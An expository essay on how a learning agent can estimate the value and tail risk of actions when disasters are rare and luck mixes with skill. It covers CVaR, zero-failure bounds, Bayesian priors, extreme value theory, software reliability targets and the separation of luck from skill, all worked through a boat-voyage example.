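# Learning What Actions Are Worth When Outcomes Are Rare and Luck Is Mixed with Skill

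## What the learner has to estimate, and why results mislead

An agent that learns from its own results takes an action, sees what follows and adjusts what it does next. The agent may be a computer program, a person or an organisation. Computer scientists call the study of such programs reinforcement learning, and most of the vocabulary comes from that field. But a ship's captain or a hospital also has to work out, from a limited number of past attempts, how good each available action is and how badly it can go wrong.

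A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The learner follows a policy over a series of trials, or episodes, and receives rewards, which are numbers that measure how well things went. The return is the total reward from a trial, so in a trial with only one step it equals the reward. The learner's record contains the situations it met, the actions it took and the rewards that followed. It doesn't include the results of actions the learner did not take, just as a captain who stayed in harbour on Tuesday never finds out what Tuesday's catch would have been.

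### The average and the tail

Most learning methods aim at the expected reward, the average reward that an action or policy would give over unlimited repetitions. A bet on a fair coin that pays 3 on heads and takes 1 on tails has an expected reward of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, although no single toss pays 1. Loss is reward with the sign reversed, so a larger loss is worse. The same bet has a loss of −3 on heads, a loss of 1 on tails and an expected loss of −1. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) use this convention for finance in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, where the loss on a portfolio is the negative of what it earns.

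Two policies can have the same average reward and still differ greatly. A bet that wins 2 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 98 in the remaining case has an expected reward of 1 (1.98 − 0.98), the same as the coin toss. But the two differ in tail risk, which is the probability and size of a policy's rare, very bad outcomes. This bet has a 1% chance of losing 98, while the coin toss can never lose more than 1.

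Conditional value at risk (CVaR) summarizes the tail as the average loss in the worst given fraction of cases. Suppose a policy produces losses of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 with equal probability. The worst third consists of the 5 and the 6, so the CVaR is 5.5. The worst five-twelfths also includes half of the 4, and the CVaR falls to (2 + 5 + 6)/2.5 = 5.2. Rockafellar and Uryasev's original definition covered only losses that vary continuously, so it did not need a rule for splitting a case. A later, general version added one. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) explains the rule with six equally likely losses like these.

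### A losing policy with a good record

Suppose policy R gains 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 200 with probability 0.01, while policy S always gives 0. The expected reward of R is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01, so S is better on average. S is also better in the tail. In the worst 1% of cases, R loses 200. In the worst 5%, one case in five is a loss of 200 and the other four are gains of 1, which count as losses of −1, so R's CVaR (the average loss over those cases) is 0.2 × 200 − 0.8 × 1 = 39.2. The CVaR of S is 0 at any fraction.

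*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) uses an equivalent formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev that is better suited to computation. If Z is the loss and 1 − α is the fraction of worst cases, CVaR is the smallest value of ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)]/(1 − α) over all thresholds ν, where E is the average over unlimited repetitions. For R and the worst 5%, the best threshold is −1, and the formula again gives −1 + (0.01 × 201)/0.05 = 39.2.

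Value at risk, the more familiar measure in finance, is a percentile, such as the loss that a policy has a 95% chance of not exceeding. For R it is −1, a gain, and it would still be −1 if the loss in a disaster were 2,000 instead of 200. Sarykalin and colleagues think this insensitivity can be a merit as well as a fault. Value at risk doesn't depend on the size of the losses beyond the percentile, where data are poorest, so estimates of it are steadier, and a CVaR computed from a badly modelled tail may do worse on new data. But the rare disaster that value at risk leaves out is the only reason to avoid R.

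A learner starts out knowing none of these numbers. If it tries R fifty times, the chance that it meets no disaster is 0.99^50, or about 0.605.

| Disasters in 50 trials of R | Probability | Average reward in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.605 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.306 | −3.02 |
| 2 or more | 0.089 | −7.04 or lower |

Six learners in ten therefore have a perfect record, and if they go by averages they conclude that R beats S. Their arithmetic is correct, and the average of a record is an unbiased estimate, so the mean of the averages over all possible learners is exactly −1.01. But each disaster lowers a fifty-trial average by 4.02, so no individual learner can arrive at the true figure. The nearest possible averages, 1 and −3.02, both miss it by 2.01. Estimates of the tail are no better. A learner without a disaster in its record computes a CVaR of −1 for the worst 5%, and a learner with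 one disaster computes 79.4.

### Rough and calm seasons

Enough further trials would solve that problem, but not a second one. Suppose each trial is equally likely to fall in a rough or a calm season, and disasters happen only in rough seasons, at a rate of 2% per trial. The overall rate is still 1%, and all the figures above hold for a learner that sails in every season. However, R gains 1 on every trial in a calm season, while its expected reward in a rough season is 0.98 − 4 = −3.02.

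A learner that uses R only in calm seasons never sees a disaster, however many trials it runs. This record doesn't mislead a learner that can tell the seasons apart and keeps sailing only in calm ones. That learner averages 0.5 a trial over both seasons, the best possible with R and S. But if the learner, or a successor who inherits its logbook, takes the record as a measure of R in general and sails all year, the average drops to −1.01.

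The season is an exogenous factor, meaning that it affects the result but the agent's actions do not affect it. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, give the example of a reservoir. The operator decides how much water to release but has no effect on the rain, and tomorrow's level is today's level plus the inflow minus the release. Treating the net inflow as exogenous is still an approximation. Evaporation depends on the water's surface area, which can depend on its level and so on past releases, so Maran and colleagues use this approximation only where the walls are roughly vertical and evaporation is negligible. They point out that when exogenous factors drive much of the variation in reward, a learner has trouble identifying what its own actions contributed and needs many more trials to tell a good policy from a poor one.

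### Luck, skill and confounding

Luck is the part of a result that comes from chance or factors outside the agent's control. Skill is the part that the agent's choices cause, measured against a stated comparison policy. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) derives an exact form of this split for decisions with many steps. It begins with an example in which two people each pick numbers for a fair lottery and one wins a million dollars. Both picks had the same expected reward, so the difference in winnings is all luck.

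The same accounting works for R. Suppose a learner chooses R without knowing the season, and the comparison policy is S. The skill in that choice is −1.01 whatever happens next, and luck accounts for the rest of the result, which is +2.01 on a trial that ends well and −198.99 on a disaster. Over many trials, the luck averages out to zero. The skill figure depends on the comparison policy and on what the learner knew. Against a policy that tosses a coin between R and S, which has an expected reward of −0.505, choosing R has a skill of −0.505 and choosing S has a skill of +0.505. If the learner could see that the season was calm, choosing R was worth 1 more than choosing S, and none of that difference was luck.

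Luck that is independent of the choice is only noise, and averaging removes it. Averaging fails under confounding, where an exogenous factor influences, or is correlated with, both the choice and the result, so that their association misstates the effect of the choice. This can happen even if a captain only partly avoids rough seasons. If a share *q* of R's trials falls in rough seasons, the recorded disaster rate tends towards 0.02*q* and the average reward towards 1 − 4.02*q*. At *q* = 0.5 this average is the true −1.01. At *q* = 0.1 it is 0.598, and a longer record only makes the learner more certain of that figure. R looks profitable whenever less than about a quarter of its trials fall in rough seasons, and if the logbook omits the season, a reader cannot correct for it.

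Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, find the same structure in driving. Unrecorded road or weather conditions may affect both a driver's decision to brake and the probability of an accident, and a method that ignores these conditions may attribute their effects to braking. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) gives a medical example in which rich patients, who are healthier in general, always take a treatment because they can afford it, while poor patients take it only when a doctor prescribes it. Comparing people who took the treatment with people who did not therefore partly compares rich with poor.

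That medical case adapts an older one about drunk and sober gamblers in a casino. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a casino to show how hard confounding can be to detect. An observer finds that two machines pay equally well when gamblers choose for themselves, and an experimenter who assigns the machines also finds them equal. But the observer and the experimenter find different payoffs, because the gamblers' inclinations are correlated with something that affects what they win.

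### What one result can prove

A good outcome from R does not show that choosing R was a good decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, argue that information that arrives only after a decision has no bearing on the decision's quality. Someone who knew R's odds, cared only about the average, and chose R over S decided badly, even if the result was a gain of 1. In Amstat News' *Winning Isn’t the Only Thing* (2026), the statistician Mark Otto uses the poker term "resulting" for the error of judging a decision by its outcome. He regards a bad decision with a good outcome as the most harmful combination, because people are rewarded before anyone notices the flaw and so learn to repeat it. Choosing R produces that combination 99 times in 100. Baron and Hershey's experiments showed that people do make this error, and Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) confirmed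 it in a preregistered replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*.

Results can still teach a learner about the odds, unless the learner already knows them. Baron and Hershey illustrate this with a deck of cards. Someone who knows nothing about the proportion of red cards in a deck can learn about it by drawing, but someone who knows that the deck is an ordinary one, and puts each card back before drawing the next, learns nothing.

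The learner does not know how risky R is. Suppose it gives equal weight to two possibilities, that R carries a 1% risk of disaster and that R is perfectly safe. The expected reward of R is then 0.5 × (−1.01) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.005, so the learner should slightly prefer S. One safe trial lowers the weight on the dangerous possibility only from 0.5 to 0.497. Fifty safe trials lower it to 0.605/1.605, or 0.377, which raises the expected reward of R to about 0.24, and the learner should now choose R. A single disaster would have shown that R is dangerous, and the learner should then have chosen S. This reasoning is correct, but if R is in fact dangerous, about six learners in ten will still see fifty safe trials and choose the worse policy.

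Results can also be evidence about another person's decision. After a bad outcome, a judge who does not know what the decision-maker knew may reasonably suspect that the odds were bad. Baron and Hershey accept that, without other information, a space-shuttle accident is fair initial evidence of poor decisions. Researchers still disagreed about how much of people's judgement by outcomes is bias and how much is this kind of inference. In *Judgment by Outcomes*, a reply to a later paper by Hershey and Baron, Lipshitz (1995) argued that researchers could study how people judge decisions by outcomes without settling that question.

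### Two different tasks

In everything so far the learner observes the reward, and a disaster, when it happens, enters the record at its full cost of 200. The task is to estimate the value of actions from those rewards. A different task arises when the outcome that matters is so rare that no feasible record will contain enough cases of it. Someone then has to construct a reward or loss function that stands in for the outcome, usually out of a proxy signal, a frequent and observable quantity that takes the rare outcome's place. (Inferring a reward function from other people's choices is a different problem again, since it starts from what people do and not from what happens to them.)

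Suppose the boat takes on water in 20% of trials in rough seasons and never in calm ones, and one in ten of the trials in which it takes on water ends in disaster, which gives the 2% rate. Over both seasons, the boat takes on water in 10% of trials, and the chance that it stays dry for fifty trials is about 0.005. A learner can then replace the real reward with a constructed one that gives 1 for every trial and subtracts 20.1 whenever the boat takes on water. This penalty is a tenth of the 201 difference between a disaster and an ordinary trial, so the constructed reward has the same average as R, −1.01. After fifty trials across both seasons, 89% of learners who use the constructed reward find R worse than S, compared with 39.5% of those who use the real one.

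The improvement depends entirely on the figure of one in ten. Fifty trials cannot supply that figure, so it must come from other boats, engineering or guesswork. If the true figure is one in thirty, R has an expected reward of +0.33, and the constructed reward steers the learner away from a good policy. More trials give the learner a more exact estimate of the average constructed reward, but no information about whether one in ten was right until disasters begin to appear in the record.

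## What a short record can show about rare losses

Fifty clean trials of R rule out some disaster rates. If one trial in five ended in disaster, the chance of fifty clean ones would be about 1 in 70,000. The rates that matter for choosing between R and S are much lower, and fifty trials provide little evidence about them.

### The zero-failure bound

If trials are independent and the disaster rate is p, then n trials are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. A common convention is to reject any rate that would give a clean record less than a 5% chance. The highest rate not rejected is an upper bound on p, and it satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so this upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

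For fifty trials without a disaster, the exact upper bound on the disaster rate is 5.8%, and the rule of three gives 6%. The expected reward of R at disaster rate p is 1 − 201p, which is −10.7 at the exact bound. The record is therefore compatible with any expected reward from −10.7 to 1.

To rule out a disaster rate of 1% with 95% confidence, the learner needs 299 trials without a disaster (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1). That would still not show that R beats S, because R only breaks even at a rate of 1/201, or about 0.5%. Ruling out that rate takes 601 clean trials. If the loss from a disaster were L instead of 200, the break-even rate would be 1/(L + 1) and the learner would need about 3(L + 1) clean trials, so this number grows roughly in proportion to the size of the loss.

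The 95% confidence applies to the procedure rather than to any one policy. If many learners each try R 299 times, just under 5% of them will see no disasters and wrongly rule out the true rate. The procedure also rejects good policies. A policy with half the break-even rate has an expected reward of 0.5 but only a 22% chance of getting through 601 trials without a disaster. A learner that decides in advance to tolerate one disaster needs 952 trials to rule out the break-even rate. All these figures apply only to the conditions of the trials, so 601 trips without a disaster in calm seasons put no limit on the risk in rough ones.

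Some learners judge a policy by its worst possible outcome, however improbable. No number of trials is enough for them. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) proves this with a version of the same calculation. Suppose that, after n trials of a perfectly safe policy, a method usually reports correctly that the worst outcome is a gain of 1. If the policy instead has a tiny disaster rate p, the record is still clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The method then has the same data as before and usually gives the same answer, which is now wrong by 201. For any n, a small enough p makes this error likely. Estimates of the average don't have this problem, because a tiny p hardly changes the average.

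A learner can regain a guarantee by making an assumption that doesn't come from the record. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) assumes that every possible outcome has a probability of at least p_min. The learner then needs on the order of 1/p_min trials of each action in each situation, up to a logarithmic factor, and no method can do substantially better. If p_min is 1%, a learner with 299 clean trials can be reasonably sure that no disaster is possible, but it cannot learn from a clean record that p_min is 1%.

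### How the prior decides the sign

The zero-failure bound leaves a range of possible disaster rates. To get a single expected reward from that range, the learner must assign a probability to each rate, starting from what it believed before the first trial. The Beta distribution is a convenient way to express this prior belief. Beta(a, b) has an average of a/(a + b) and works like an earlier record of *a* disasters and *b* clean trials, although *a* and *b* need not be whole numbers. After n clean trials it becomes Beta(a, b + n), and the average disaster rate falls to a/(a + b + n). Since the expected reward of R is 1 − 201p, the learner needs only this average to choose between R and S.

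| Prior | Average disaster rate before any trial | After 50 clean trials | Expected reward of R after 50 clean trials | Clean trials before R looks better than S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 1.92% (1/52) | −2.87 | 200 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0.98% | −0.97 | 100 |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.67% | −0.34 | 102 |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% | 0.17% | +0.67 | 11 |

Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally probable. Statisticians often use it or Beta(0.5, 0.5) to represent ignorance. Neither is neutral about R, since both start with an expected disaster rate of 50%, which is implausibly high for voyages that captains choose to make.

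The last two priors are more realistic, and both have a mean equal to R's true rate of 1%. They still give different estimates after fifty clean trials. Beta(1, 99) is equivalent to a hundred earlier trials, so fifty more clean ones lower its mean only from 1% to 0.67%. Beta(0.1, 9.9) is equivalent to only ten, and it puts most of its probability on rates very close to zero, with a small chance of much higher ones. A learner with this prior starts with the correct expected reward of −1.01, but its estimate becomes positive after eleven clean trials.

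All four learners have the same record and apply the same rule correctly, so their priors determine whether they expect a positive or negative reward from R. If one of the fifty trials had ended in disaster, the expected reward of R would have been negative under every prior in the table.

With a uniform prior, a learner favours R after 200 clean trials, while the zero-failure bound requires 601. Most of that difference comes from the standard of proof. A learner that compares averages needs only a slight advantage to favour R. If it must be 95% sure that the loss rate is below the break-even point, it needs 600 clean trials with the uniform prior, one fewer than the bound requires.

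### Why the tail needs a larger sample

CVaR is harder to estimate than an average because few trials fall in the tail. If τ is the fraction of worst cases, a record of n trials contains about τn of them, which *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) defines as the effective sample size. With fifty trials and τ set to 1%, the effective sample size is half a trial.

*The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) proves that τn is the right order of magnitude for a learner choosing from a finite list of options. The proof embeds an ordinary learning problem in the tail, so that each trial supplies one observation from that problem with probability τ and otherwise reveals nothing useful. A method that could learn CVaR from many fewer trials would also solve the ordinary problem with fewer observations than that problem is known to require.

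Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula might suggest that even more trials are needed. For returns, where low values are bad, it gives CVaR as a threshold minus 1/τ times the mean shortfall below that threshold. In an example from *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026), τ is 0.1, the threshold is 0.5 and there is a 4% chance of falling short of it by 0.5. The mean shortfall is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, so the CVaR is 0.5 − 0.02/0.1 = 0.3. A learner that estimates the 4% chance as 5% gets the mean shortfall wrong by 0.005 and the CVaR wrong by 0.05, ten times as much. Since the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, offsetting a factor of 1/τ would seem to take 1/τ² times as many trials.

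Fewer trials are needed because the shortfall is usually zero and so varies little. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) bounds this variation for returns between 0 and 1. The variance of the shortfall cannot exceed its mean, and at the threshold the learner selects, the mean is at most τ plus an estimation error that shrinks with experience. After n trials, the standard error of the mean shortfall is at most about √(τ/n), and dividing by τ gives 1/√(τn). The number of trials needed therefore grows with 1/τ, in agreement with the effective sample size.

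Chen's result concerns learners that act while they learn. Their usual performance measure is regret, the total CVaR they give up over K trials compared with the best policy. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, proved that with S situations and A actions, no method can guarantee regret below the order of √(SAK/τ). Their proof that their own algorithm reaches this limit covered only returns that vary continuously, which excludes a policy like R that has two possible results. Chen showed that the same algorithm reaches the limit for any distribution of returns.

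This settles how regret grows, but only for very long records. Chen notes that other terms in the bound, which grow with 1/τ, can dominate when τ is small. The constants are also large. With three situations, two actions, two steps per trial and a focus on the worst 1% of outcomes, the bound after 100 million trials is still larger than the greatest possible regret. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that for a learner with fifty or even fifty thousand trials.

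The number of samples needed also depends on where the learner applies CVaR. The learner applies it once, to the total return, in the results of Chen and of Wang and colleagues, so a policy may pass through very dangerous situations as long as the total remains acceptable. Deng and colleagues apply it at every step, which makes the learner more cautious. For small τ, their method needs a number of samples proportional to 1/τ², but they prove only that any method needs at least a number proportional to 1/τ. Mortensen and Talebi later claimed a proof that 1/τ² is necessary, which would close the gap. However, their proof sets the probability of a good outcome at (1 + τ)/2, and one step requires that probability to be at least 1 − τ, so the proof does not settle the question for τ below one third.

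These guarantees all cover the worst distribution a learner might face, and many distributions are easier. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026), a work on quantitative investment, gives figures for smooth losses without extreme outliers. The standard error for the worst twentieth of losses is 2.47 times that of the mean, so matching the precision of the mean takes about six times as many observations. It doesn't take twenty times as many because observations outside the tail also help locate where it begins.

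R is far from smooth. Its average reward is 1 − 201p and its CVaR for the worst 5% is −1 + 4,020p, as long as p is at most 5%. Both depend on the unknown rate p, and an error in estimating p changes the CVaR twenty times as much as the average. The learner needs 1,600 trials to bring the standard error of R's CVaR down to 10, when the true value is 39.2. After those trials, the standard error of the average is 0.5.

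Losses with no practical upper limit are harder still to estimate. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) covers losses whose variance may be infinite. Halving the error takes about four times as many trials when the variance is finite. If the highest finite moment is only the 1.5th, the paper's bounds imply that it takes eight times as many.

### Extrapolating from moderate losses

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that tries to estimate the risk of disastrous losses from large but less severe ones, without waiting for disasters to happen. According to *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025), plain averaging needs on the order of 1/(τε²) trials to estimate the risk in the worst fraction τ of outcomes with a relative error of ε, and more for higher confidence. For the worst 1% and an error of 10%, that is at least 10,000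 trials. If the tail of the distribution has a regular shape, extrapolation can extend the estimate to losses so rare that the record contains about one of them.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, build a learning algorithm on the standard procedure. The analyst chooses a threshold u and keeps only the losses above it. The amount by which each loss exceeds u is its exceedance, y. For a wide class of distributions, as u rises, the exceedances come to follow a generalized Pareto distribution, in which the probability of an exceedance larger than y is

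(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The parameter σ sets the scale, and the shape parameter ξ determines how quickly large losses become rare. If ξ is negative, no exceedance can be larger than σ/|ξ|. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), and each increase of σ in y divides the probability by about 2.7. If ξ is positive, the probability falls only as a power of y, and losses many times larger than any in the record remain possible.

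Once the analyst has estimates of σ and ξ, CVaR follows from a formula. Let *s* be the fraction of trials above the threshold divided by τ. Then, if the tail of interest lies beyond the threshold and ξ is below 1,

CVaR = u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ],

or u + σ(1 + ln s) if ξ is zero.

Suppose a fleet has made 1,000 trips, 50 of them with damage above a threshold of 10, and σ is 5. The worst 0.1% of trips is a single trip, so a direct estimate is nearly useless. In the formula, *s* is 0.05/0.001 = 50.

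| Shape ξ | Average damage in the worst 0.1% of trips |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 19 |
| 0 | 35 |
| 0.4 | 97 |
| 0.8 | 718 |
| 1 or more | infinite |

Fifty exceedances do not determine the shape parameter ξ very well. Under the usual large-sample formula, the standard error of a maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ is (1 + ξ)/√50, or about 0.2 when ξ is 0.4. An interval of two standard errors either side runs from 0 to 0.8, and over that range, with σ held at 5, the estimated damage rises from 35 to 718. Extrapolation therefore replaces the lack of tail cases with uncertainty about ξ, and the damage estimate is extremely sensitive to ξ.

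At a shape of 1 or more, the average exceedance is infinite, and so are the expected loss and the CVaR. The average of any record is finite, but it never converges as the record grows, because a loss eventually arrives that outweighs all the earlier ones. Pérez Mendoza and Godin estimate the shape from the mean and variance of the exceedances as ½ × (1 − mean²/variance). This expression is always below one half, so a learner that relies on it will calculate a finite CVaR even if the true one is infinite. Pérez Mendoza and Godin state that their method requires a shape below one half, but a user cannot tell from the estimate whether that condition holds.

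If the threshold is too low, the generalized Pareto distribution may not describe the exceedances well, but raising the threshold leaves fewer of them to fit. Pérez Mendoza and Godin choose the threshold with a series of statistical tests and use the plain estimate of CVaR if no threshold passes. They note that passing such a test does not prove that the tail has the assumed form.

None of this can help with R. In a clean record every loss is −1, so there are no larger losses to extrapolate from. A safe policy that always gains 1 would produce the same record, so no formula applied to the record could distinguish the two. A few disasters would not help either, because they would all be the same size. The variance of the exceedances would then be zero, and the expression for the shape would divide by zero. R is outside the class of distributions that the theory covers because its whole tail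 is a single value.

Extreme value theory works when a disaster is a larger version of an ordinary loss. Floods are an example, because they are extreme cases of high water, so records of high water contain information about them. But if a boat's everyday losses come from torn nets and its disasters from capsizing, records of a thousand torn nets may give an excellent estimate of the worst net damage and little information about losses from capsizing.

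### Failure rates of one in a billion

Calculating how much a failure-free record can show matters most where a failure would be catastrophic, because designers then aim for a very low failure rate. In civil aviation, the usual target for failures that could destroy an aircraft is below one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous operation. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than three centuries. Researchers have since made the same kind of calculation for miles driven by driverless cars.

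Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked whether a Bayesian assessor could do better. If a system has run for a time t without failure, and the assessor began with almost no opinion about its failure rate, the probability that it survives a further time t is about one half. The uniform prior gives nearly the same answer for R, since the probability of fifty more clean trials after the first fifty is 51/101. A thousand hours of testing without failure therefore supports predictions for roughly the next thousand hours, but not for the next billion.

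A stronger prior would justify a stronger claim, but the claim would then rest mostly on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini found that an assessor who reaches great confidence after a short test must have been nearly as confident before it. Evidence from similar systems, good development practice, redundancy and mathematical proof can also raise confidence, but they judged that none of these could raise it to the level the target requires.

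Butler and Finelli (1993) came to a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and examined redundancy in detail. Redundancy would make the target testable if the programs failed independently. Suppose three teams write separate programs for the same task, the system follows the majority, and each program fails once in 100,000 hours. With independent failures, two programs would then fail in the same hour with a probability of about 3 in 10 billion, which meets the target. Demonstrating the failure rate of a single program takes only 300,000 hours of testing, or one year on 34 machines.

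The gain depends entirely on the programs failing independently. If two of them share a fault that makes them fail together once in 100 million hours, the system misses the target by a factor of ten, and testers would need on the order of 100 million hours to notice. Butler and Finelli concluded that verifying independence at this level takes as much testing as verifying the complete system. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson (1986), 27 programs written separately to one specification failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

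Both papers allow evidence other than a count of clean hours. One option is to measure a more frequent stage of the failure, but this depends on an untested link, like the boat's figure of one in ten.

### When the size of the loss is also unknown

So far, the learner has known that a disaster means a loss of 200. Economists have studied a harder case, in which the learner does not know how bad the worst outcomes are. They found that a finite record may leave the expected value undefined or infinite. Unlike the infinite CVaR above, this can happen even when every distribution the learner considers possible has a thin tail.

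*A Note on Some Limitations of CRRA Utility* (Geweke, 2001) examines constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), a standard assumption about how much people value consumption. In one common version, the utility of consuming C is −1/C, so halving consumption always makes utility twice as negative. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The expected utility is then −exp(−m + s²/2), which is finite for every value of s.

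The learner, however, has to estimate s from a finite record and average over all the values that remain possible. The term exp(s²/2) is 1.6 for a standard deviation of 1, about 270,000 for 5, and about 5 × 10^21 for 10. The average is infinite unless the learner's probability for large values of s falls faster than this term grows. Under the usual priors for an unknown variance, the probability falls only as a power of s, so expected utility is minus infinity. More data make a large s less probable, but the probability still falls only as a power of s, so expected utility remains minus infinity for every finite record.

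*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) applies this reasoning to climate change. Past data cannot rule out a very strong response of temperature to greenhouse gases, or very severe damage from it. Under Weitzman's assumptions, society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount of consumption today to secure one more unit in the future, a result he called a dismal theorem. He did not take the infinity literally. He put a floor under consumption, which makes the amount finite, and argued that the amount then depends heavily on a floor that nobody knows how to set.

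Nordhaus replied in several papers, including *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). The theorem needs both a sufficiently fat tail and a utility function that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, and he considered this combination a special case. He also objected that a society with such preferences would sacrifice almost everything to remove a tiny probability of extinction from any source, while real people and governments accept small risks of catastrophe in return for modest benefits.

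Nordhaus's objection is a good reason to reject an infinite answer, but it does not determine the floor. Suppose consumption today is 1, with a utility of −1, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it falls to the floor. If the floor is 1% of today's consumption, that chance lowers expected utility by about 0.01 and hardly matters. If the floor is 0.01%, the same chance lowers it by about 1, as much as losing half of consumption for certain. A record of ordinary years is equally consistent with both floors.

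## When luck can be separated from skill

A longer record reduces the error from seeing too few disasters, but it is not enough to determine how much of a result came from the agent's choices. That also depends on what the result can be compared with. Determining it is easiest when many agents have each attempted the same task many times.

### Many agents and many trials

Suppose each agent has its own true success rate and makes n attempts. Its observed rate is the true rate plus luck. If the luck is independent from one attempt to the next and unrelated to the true rate, the variances add:

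variance of observed rates = skill variance + luck variance / n.

Skill variance is the variance of the true rates across agents, and luck variance is the variance of a single attempt around the agent's own true rate. Only the luck term shrinks as the number of attempts, n, grows.

To estimate one agent's true rate, start from the group's average and move part of the way towards the agent's observed rate. The fraction of the distance that gives the smallest mean squared error is

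w = skill variance / (skill variance + luck variance / n).

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls every observed rate towards the average.

If agents' success rates average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.02, most agents lie between 0.46 and 0.54, and the variance due to skill is 0.02² = 0.0004. The variance due to luck is about 0.25 for a single attempt and 0.25/n for the success rate over n attempts. Each agent therefore needs 625 attempts before skill accounts for half of the observed variance. If an agent succeeds in 55% of 100 attempts, the best estimate of its true rate is 50.7%, because the observed rate gets a weight of 0.14 and the average gets the rest. The estimate rises to 52.5% if the agent succeeds in 55% of 625 attempts, and to 54.7% if it does so over 10,000.

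The same rule applies to the Beta priors for R's disaster rate. For Beta(a, b), luck variance divided by skill variance is a + b, so the weight on the record is n/(n + a + b). Under Beta(1, 99), fifty clean trials get a weight of 50/150, which is why they lowered the estimate by a third. A lone learner had to assume its prior, but someone with records from a whole group can estimate one by subtracting the luck variance from the observed variance. The group has to be large. With 100 attempts per agent, luck alone would give the observed rates a variance of 0.0025 and skill raises it to 0.0029, a difference that exceeds two standard errors only with more than 300 agents.

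Skill takes longer to separate from luck when disasters are rare. Suppose half of all captains have a disaster on 0.5% of voyages and the other half on 1.5%. The second group is three times as dangerous, yet each captain needs about 395 voyages before skill accounts for half the variance in their records. After fifty voyages, the estimate of a captain's disaster rate puts a weight of 0.11 on the captain's own record and the rest on the 1% average for all captains. That estimate is 1.11% for a captain with one disaster and 0.89% for a captain with none.

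Large groups also produce impressive records by chance. Foster, Stine and Young (2011), in *A Markov Test for Alpha*, point out that if none of 100 mutual funds can beat the market, a test with a 5% error rate will still pass five of them on average. The usual correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of funds. By their test, the record of Berkshire Hathaway's shares had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising without skill, but if Berkshire is treated as the best of 500 shares, the corrected figure is nearly one half.

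Even a perfect decomposition only separates what persists from what doesn't, and circumstances can persist as well as skill. If two captains always choose R, but one sails only in calm seasons and the other only in rough ones, their averages settle at 1 and −3.02, and the formula counts the whole difference as skill.

### Dividing a single result

A single result can also be divided exactly, without any group to compare it with, by someone who knows the odds. The method of Pan and Schölkopf starts from a comparison policy. Let V(s) be the expected return from situation s onwards under that policy. The advantage of an action is how much better it is, in expected return, than the policy's average in the same situation. If the action brings a reward r and leads to a next situation s′, which may be random, its advantage is

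A = r + E[V(s′)] − V(s).

The situation that actually follows may be better or worse than expected. Pan and Schölkopf attribute this difference to an imaginary second agent called nature, which picks the next situation with the environment's own probabilities. Nature's advantage is

B = V(s′) − E[V(s′)].

Adding the two gives A + B = r + V(s′) − V(s). Over a whole trial, each V(s′) cancels against the V(s) of the following step. Only the value of the starting situation remains, because nothing further can happen at the end. The return G is therefore

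G = V(s₀) + sum of all A + sum of all B,

or average value plus skill plus luck. (Pan and Schölkopf also include a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. It makes no difference to trials as short as these.) If nothing in the environment is random, every B is zero and only the agent's actions can move the return away from its average.

If the comparison policy picks R or S with equal probability, the identity gives R the same skill and luck as before. In Pan and Schölkopf's formulation, the situation and the action determine the reward, so R's random outcome has to be modeled as a move by nature to either a safe return worth 1 or a disaster worth −200.

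| What happens | Average value | Choice | Luck | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, safe return | −0.505 | −0.505 | +2.01 | 1 |
| R, disaster | −0.505 | −0.505 | −198.99 | −200 |
| S | −0.505 | +0.505 | 0 | 0 |

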